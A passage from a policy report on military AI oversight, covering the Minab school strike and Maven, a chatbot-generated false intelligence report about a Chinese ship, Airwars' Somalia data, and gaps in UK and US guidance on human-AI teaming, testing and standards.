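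| What part did AI play? | It sped up the work and did not flag the old data | Cooper said that people make the final decisions to strike; Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence its software was at fault |
| Is the review finished? | Nearly complete for months | The investigation is still under way |

Cooper's remark about final decisions comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* relays Bloomberg's report of his testimony.

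### Three accounts of what AI had to do with it

A database had listed the school as a military building years earlier, and nothing in this reporting shows that software made that classification. The error could have killed the same people if staff had planned the strike on paper. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common kind of human error was more likely. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to a probable intelligence error.

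According to Bloomberg's later account, AI played an indirect role because Maven sped up the preparation of targets, leaving less time for the checks that might have caught the old record. The 1,000 or more targets on the first day work out to about one every 86 seconds. Former officials quoted in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) said that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that people may have been unable to keep up. Yet the compound was a fixed site that had been in the database for years, which suggests there was time to check it earlier.

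CNN's sources, by contrast, told Cohen that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and had done so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the platform where the Pentagon develops targets.

This is hard to reconcile with staff expecting Maven to flag the problem and finding that it didn't. Both accounts could be true if the warning appeared in one system while the people preparing targets were using another, or if the alert covered the age of the record but nobody had a way to see that the building had changed. For a project team, the remedy depends on who saw the warning. If it never reached the right people, a better display could help. If commanders saw it and went ahead, another warning probably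 wouldn't stop them either, and the system needs a rule that blocks the target until a named person has rechecked it. It would also help to know how many targets carried the same warning, because if most did, commanders could have learned very little about Minab from it.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. That judgement doesn't depend on which account of the software is right.

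### How slowly the lessons travelled

US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the war's first month, so lessons from Minab were urgently needed. Analysts completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had still not begun in early July, according to Cohen. CNN's sources said CENTCOM had also restricted access to interviews with people involved in the strike to a handful of officers, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

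A US official defended the delay to CNN, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official said CENTCOM needed more time after receiving the findings in April because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That may be a good reason to wait before assigning blame, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a warning about old database entries.

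The US Air Force avoids this conflict after serious crashes by running two investigations. One is confidential and is meant only to prevent similar crashes, so witnesses can speak freely, while the other produces a report for legal and public use. A confidential investigation like this could have sent targeting staff a one-page notice in March.

By September, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's coverage. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

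These changes address the failures that Bloomberg described, but Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst may remove a school from one target list while the old entry stays in the database, where the next planner or another tool can still read it. Some defence officials remain worried about this kind of error. It is also unclear how well the new checks work. CENTCOM could test them by planting outdated records in an exercise and counting how many the checks miss.

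### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine open sources with secret signals intelligence about the ship's cargo list, then used AI to turn the results into a report, according to Feng (2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in a Chinese state newspaper, recounts CNN's reporting on the incident. The analyst's report circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and a boarding party was getting ready when a closer review found the mistake.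 One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

The analyst could presumably have checked the chatbot's answer against the cargo list. Checking was harder for later readers, since a finished report normally presents conclusions without the conversation that produced them. If the chatbot also wrote the text, its fluency gave them no clue that the answer needed checking. At each step, readers could reasonably assume that somebody earlier had checked the source.

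Four anonymous sources support the story, and CENTCOM had not responded when The Straits Times carried *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN didn't specify what the ship was really carrying and couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The cause of the error is also unclear. The chatbot may have misread a technical term, invented a match or been given a bad translation, and each would need a different fix.

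The late review prevented a boarding, so this was a near miss. A good follow-up would record which piece of evidence exposed the error and why nobody had looked at it sooner. As in a product recall, the command should also find every other report made with the same tool and method, starting with those that someone is about to act on. It can do this only if reports record which parts an AI wrote and from which sources.

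### More strikes and more deaths in Somalia

These cases can show how things go wrong, but not whether AI makes civilian harm more common overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examines that question through the early use of Maven in Somalia. The Pentagon introduced Maven's image-recognition software at an airbase there in December 2017, and the study compares the two years on either side. The figures below, apart from deaths per strike, come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version published by The Intercept.

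| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death toll per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence on its own, because a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The fractions correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes before and a little over 30 of 153 afterwards.

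The design can't show that Maven caused any of this, because it compares one country before and after a date, and other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The public also doesn't know which strikes used AI. The study acknowledges this and calls firm conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible".

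A stronger design would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that didn't, or compare Somalia with a place where the rules loosened but Maven wasn't used. The first comparison would need records that the Pentagon keeps secret. Without them, the finding of "no evidence" of reduced harm is accurate but limited, because the data couldn't have revealed a benefit even if there was one. The figures do weaken the case for citing early Maven as proof that AI makes strikes more precise.

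Shabibi also describes a strike that may have been a mistake even though the software apparently detected a real vehicle. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. An accuracy figure for detecting vehicles does not measure how reliably the people inside them are identified.

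### Errors that software can catch

The Minab record is also a fairly good argument for automating more of the checks on targets. The school's playground had been visible in commercial images since 2018, but no person compared them with the target list in time. Software could make that comparison for every target every night. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

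Suppose 50 of 1,000 planned targets have dangerously outdated records, and a proper human check takes half an hour. Checking all of them takes 500 hours. If software flags 90% of the outdated records and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, people have 140 targets to examine:

*(0.9 × 50) + (0.1 × 950) = 45 + 95 = 140*

That takes 70 hours, or about one eight-hour shift for nine people. Five outdated records still go undetected, but without the software, the same nine people could check only 144 randomly chosen targets in a shift and would find about seven of the 50. These rates are invented, and a real screening tool might do much worse. A crude rule flagging every record more than a year old could easily produce 800 flags, and commanders in a hurry would learn to click past them.

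Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, according to an article carried by Air Force Times. Critics of automated targeting can cite these Pentagon figures, but they date from a 2024 report, so the current system may be considerably better. Identifying objects is also harder than flagging a target for a second look, which only requires software to notice that two sources disagree. A wrong flag takes up half an hour of somebody's time. The benefit of flagging depends on using sources that are independent of the database and on holding each flagged target until someone has examined it.

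## Where current guidance falls short

After the Minab strike, no American rule required commanders to stop using Maven while they found out what had gone wrong. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes one. Under this rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions and start an independent review, and the public would get an explanation of the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new versions once a service has failed too often. The rule would need to define "credible" carefully, or an enemy could get a useful tool suspended by inventing casualties.

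In CNN's account of the strike, commanders bypassed existing warnings about old intelligence. New guidance can add a missing rule, but it does little to stop people from ignoring warnings and rules.

### Practice in 2022 and since

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that AI developers often did not follow existing good practice in human systems integration (HSI), and that few analysed the context of use. It attributed this largely to the AI coming from research groups and civilian companies, which rarely use HSI. It also found little guidance on keeping a human-AI team working when conditions go beyond what the AI can handle.

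Its example of neglected context is a system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes. The system matched specialists in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, and researchers learned why only by visiting them.

Much has changed on paper since then. Britain's directive on dependable AI and the Pentagon's test manual both date from late 2024, and both require projects to consider the people as well as the model. Evidence about practice is thinner. In summer 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the US Department of Defense about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarises the answers:

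- Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Four said that their offices had not identified operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

GAO cautions that ten cases can't represent the whole department. The first answer is also ambiguous, because a project might have a good requirement about operators catching errors that no one has linked to a principle. Still, Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledge projects don't always closely follow the guidelines.

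The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) draws on statements by the senior officers responsible for AI in the ministry's organisations. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry describes its progress as "at a formative stage" and gives no figures for how many projects analysed the context of use or tested with users, so it is unclear whether the practice the National Academies criticised has improved.

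When people don't follow guidance, the best remedy is probably someone nearby whose job is to help them. The ministry reports early success with working-level officers for responsible AI, who act much like a unit's safety representatives and can take problems to the senior officer. The Pentagon is less well placed. Its council for responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April 2026, according to Oliverio.

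### No agreed pass marks

The air base's commander set the requirement that operators correct 90% of the aid's errors, because there was no published figure to use. British policy requires acceptance criteria but leaves each project to choose them, and each American service's test authority sets its own threshold. The National Academies mention a US standard from 2021 that rates systems from 1 to 9 on "human readiness". The scale measures how far the human factors work has progressed and doesn't set a limit on how many errors people may miss.

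Without an agreed method, two sensible commanders can set very different standards for how many of the aid's misses operators must catch. The aid misses one hostile drone every two shifts, or 45 in a 30-day month with three shifts a day. Operators who catch 90% of these misses still let four or five drones through. A commander who would accept only one a month needs a catch rate of about 98%. The trial then needs 134 planted misses, all of them caught, instead of the 29 needed for 90%. Two bases could run the same software and both report that their crews had passed, while one accepted over four times as many missed drones as the other.

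A standard method for working out the required catch rate would be more useful than a single national figure, since an aid that sorts spare parts doesn't need the same standard as one whose errors could do serious harm. Civil aviation sets its requirements by severity, so engineers have to show that a failure capable of destroying a large airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate that level of reliability for a tired operator, but defence could use the same reasoning. Its method could start from the harm an uncorrected error might do, set a tolerable number of such errors per month, and work back to the catch rate.

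Until such a method exists, the team should record its calculation next to the pass mark and share its results with the next project. Projects don't yet do this kind of sharing routinely. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four US agencies, including the Pentagon, and recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from them. The agencies agreed.

### Updates that outrun the tests

Five of the six stages in JSP 912 come before a system enters service, which suits equipment that stays the same for years. According to the National Academies, most of the literature on military requirements also assumes that software performs the same way every time, so a team can fairly easily establish whether it meets the requirements.

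At the base, planting 58 errors among ordinary contacts takes nearly six shifts, or about two days. This is manageable if the supplier updates the aid once a year. If the supplier updated it every night, as the US Air Force hopes to do with some software on its uncrewed jets, each version would be replaced before its trial had finished. The British directive requires projects to involve users in testing after retraining, but the ministry accepts that turning its policy into guidance for specific uses is still an "ongoing task". Guidance on how much to retest after a small change seems to be unfinished.

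A workable remedy is for the contract to specify which changes trigger which tests. American regulators already approve some such plans in advance for medical devices that use AI. The base could run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 stored recordings. If the labels differed on 20, operators could review them all in about five minutes. A new display or a new pattern of errors would trigger the full trial, and the supplier would hold back further updates until the trial ended. Stored recordings can't show how the new version handles a drone that nobody has recorded, so the base would also need a quick way to return to the old version.

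### Tools that staff adopt for themselves

The Pentagon's test manual does not apply to generative AI, and Britain's directive excludes common office tools when their output carries little risk. Much of what 1.7 million people do on GenAI.mil is therefore not covered by the firmest rules for testing people and AI together.

New guidance has been slow to arrive. In 2023, GAO recommended department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and in May 2025 the Pentagon still listed guidelines for generative AI as forthcoming. In October 2026, the department issued AI procurement guidance to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A model that meets both aims could still make mistakes in routine tasks, such as reading a ship's cargo list.

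Human factors integration (HFI) is hard to apply to these tools because it starts from a known job. A target audience description that covered 1.7 million people would be too general to help anyone design a display. The analyst who produced the false report about the Chinese ship may well have been using a chatbot that nobody had designed or tested for writing intelligence reports.

Writing rules for a task is more practical than writing them for a tool. The Pentagon has done this for one task, AI-assisted software development. Its procedures took effect on 8 September 2026, eight days after its chief information officer signed them, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. An intelligence branch could write its own page of rules for reports. The analyst would mark any text that an AI wrote and open the source for each claim that could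 lead to action. A second person would repeat that check before release.

Ready-made models can also change owner or supplier. Hudson relays a Reuters report that Palantir faced removing Anthropic's technology from Maven. Staff would then have to learn the replacement's weaknesses from scratch. A project can at least require its supplier to give notice of any swap and allow time for a retest.

### Several AI systems behind one decision

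Most guidance deals with one system at a time because projects buy systems that way. Boardman and McNeish left open how people keep control when several systems interact, and the UK Ministry of Defence notes that the work gets more complex when organisations embed new AI tools in existing equipment.

Suppose the base adds a second aid that uses only camera images, while the first now uses only radar. Each misses 5% of hostile drones. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same drone 0.25% of the time, or once in 40 shifts. But if both learned from the same wrongly labelled examples and always fail together, they both miss one every two shifts. In either case, the operator sees two systems agreeing and cannot tell how reliable that agreement is.

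The remedy the National Academies suggested in 2022 was to map how operations depend on each AI system and find out what else suffers if one degrades or fails. For the base, the map could be a single page listing each AI output, the data behind it, the people and systems that use it, and what they should do without it. Two outputs with the same source would stand out. Testers could then plant one wrong record at the start of the chain and see whether anyone catches it before it reaches the duty officer. The base commander should probably be responsible for the map, since each project team is responsible only for its own purchase.

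### Human factors, safety and legal review

The UK's JSP 936 requires the analysis of how people and AI divide the work to feed into the safety case and the legal review, but in practice the specialists involved may seldom meet. The Ministry of Defence credits successful AI projects to mixed teams and lists cyber, data, legal, ethical, commercial and technical specialists among their members, but not human factors specialists. The list gives examples and may not be complete, but the omission is surprising because the same document says success depends on effective human-machine teaming.

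In the United States, separate policies cover human systems integration (HSI), autonomous weapons and testing. The base's aid only labels drones, so it might not count as a weapon. According to Hudson, the House's version of the 2027 defence bill would narrow this gap by extending AI policy to systems that materially influence planning, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack.

The danger is that a lawyer or safety engineer approves the system on an assumption about people that a later trial disproves. The findings in this table are invented, apart from the 90 seconds, which comes from the earlier example of frozen labels:

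| Assumption | Who relies on it | What a trial finds |
|---|---|---|
| The operator compares every label with the camera picture | Legal reviewer | With two drones approaching, operators skip the picture half the time |
| The crew starts the manual procedure within 30 seconds of a failure | Safety engineer | It takes 90 seconds |
| The duty officer can cancel jamming | Both | The control works, but the officer is already dealing with the next drone |

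A simple remedy is to record these assumptions in the HFI register, each with a measured figure and the name of the person who relies on it. If a trial or an update changed the figure, that person would have to decide whether the approval still stands. British projects already have to keep this register, so they would only need to add one column.

### Guidance that people can't read

According to the web entry for *JSP 936* Part 2, the ethical risk toolkit, readers should ask their partner in the ministry or its science laboratory for access. A new bidder may have no such partner. It can use a public set of discussion cards that refer to the toolkit's content, but the cards come with a disclaimer that they don't replace the risk assessment. The bidder may therefore have to price the assessment without seeing the instructions for it.

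There may be good reasons to protect some of the toolkit, such as examples based on real weaknesses. The case for protecting the questions seems weaker, so the ministry could publish them and withhold the examples. Meanwhile, bidders should ask in writing for the relevant parts during the tender.

Military staff also have trouble getting access to tools and information about models. In GAO's survey, a Marine Corps respondent said that tools for responsible AI weren't available in the classified environment. An Air Force respondent said that the data, algorithms and characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models weren't transparent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). To measure the aid's errors, the base needs a contractual right to run its own recordings through the model and to see the supplier's test results for each type of drone and weather. It doesn't need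 the supplier's code. British defence organisations have told the ministry that they urgently need more consistent contract terms, and these two rights would be a good start.

### New standards on human oversight

Civilian standards bodies are working on some of the same problems:

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Keeping AI systems controllable, including handing over control | Published in 2024 |
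| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight of AI | Draft, with a ballot from November 2025 |
| EN 18229-3 | Human oversight of AI | Draft, with a British version in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25880 | How organisations put human-machine teaming into practice | Early project |

ISO/IEC 42105 will give guidance on how people control and monitor AI. ISO (2025) intends it for all types of organisation, which would include armed forces. The draft was open for public comment in Germany until 16 February 2026, and the final version appears not to have been published yet.

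It builds on TS 8200 (ISO, 2024), which a project can use now. The specification covers whether people can observe the system's state, how control is transferred, the cost of the transfer, and how to handle uncertainty during it. These are the right questions for the base to ask about the moment when the labels freeze.

The European draft fits military projects less well. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the British draft of the same document. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so a weapons maker has no reason under the Act to follow the framework, although a company selling the same software to airports might. ISO's registered project on human-machine teaming is the closest to the subject of this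 report, but a working group has only prepared a first draft.

A general standard also has to suit banks and hospitals, so a military team would need to add its own conditions, such as an enemy who deceives the sensors or a jammed radio link. The team could reasonably cite TS 8200 in contracts today and use the drafts as checklists, since the drafts' wording may still change.

### The American push for speed

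Since 2025, American policy has focused mainly on speeding up AI adoption. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy sets new timelines and calls for measuring how new AI affects missions, according to GAO. It also redefines responsible AI to include using models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. NSPM-11, the June presidential memorandum, orders faster adoption and revokes some Biden administration restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also directs the Pentagon to adopt advanced models from several vendors faster, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

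Opinions differ on how much oversight the memorandum keeps. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* says the memorandum maintains oversight linked to civil liberties, privacy, reliability and accountability. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says it pays "lip service" to rights and the law. The most useful analysis for suppliers is *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), in which the law firm Crowell expects the memorandum's aims for assurance and accountability to become contract requirements. Until that happens, nobody can say how demanding those requirements will be.

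Staff cuts may matter more than the wording of any policy. The Pentagon has shrunk its operational testing office and its civilian harm staff. A rule that requires independent review of a test plan or a target achieves little when nobody has time to do the review. GAO found that the department had no plan to review the effects of its wider civilian job cuts, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. A project team can't reverse these cuts, but it can name the people who will do each check, include their posts in the cost of the system, and report any empty post as a risk.

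### Whether more rules would help

Many people in defence think the present rules are enough, or already too many. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's rhetoric and reality. The committee said AI was too often "treated as a novelty", and it wants the ministry to become more comfortable with risk and rapid development. The British Army told the ministry that governance of AI "should not be overly bureaucratic". Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reports that a memo from US Defense Secretary Hegseth is meant to reform the long approval process for counter-drone weapons. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office says its move within the department lets it work faster.

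On the base's earlier figures, some of them invented, operators miss two hostile drones a shift without the aid and 1.45 with it, so each month of delay means about 50 more missed drones. That is a strong argument against spending six months on approvals. But a trial lasting six shifts would add only about three missed drones on the same figures, which is a weak reason to skip it.

The Defence Committee's report is also not evidence that existing safeguards are sufficient, because the committee chose not to examine whether the UK Ministry of Defence uses AI safely and accountably. A House of Lords committee had already covered those questions for AI weapons. Some evidence suggests that clear rules speed up work. The ministry reports that JSP 936 gave project teams more confidence to go ahead and helped companies understand what the ministry wanted, though this is its view of its own policy.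 Several of the gaps also waste time, since every team now has to invent its own method for setting pass marks and plan for retesting updates.

The sceptics have a stronger case against adding new compulsory analyses. In their statements, the British senior officers all cited a shortage of suitably qualified people, which the ministry calls its most significant challenge in adopting AI responsibly. The same few specialists would have to do any new analysis, probably in time they would otherwise spend on trials with operators.
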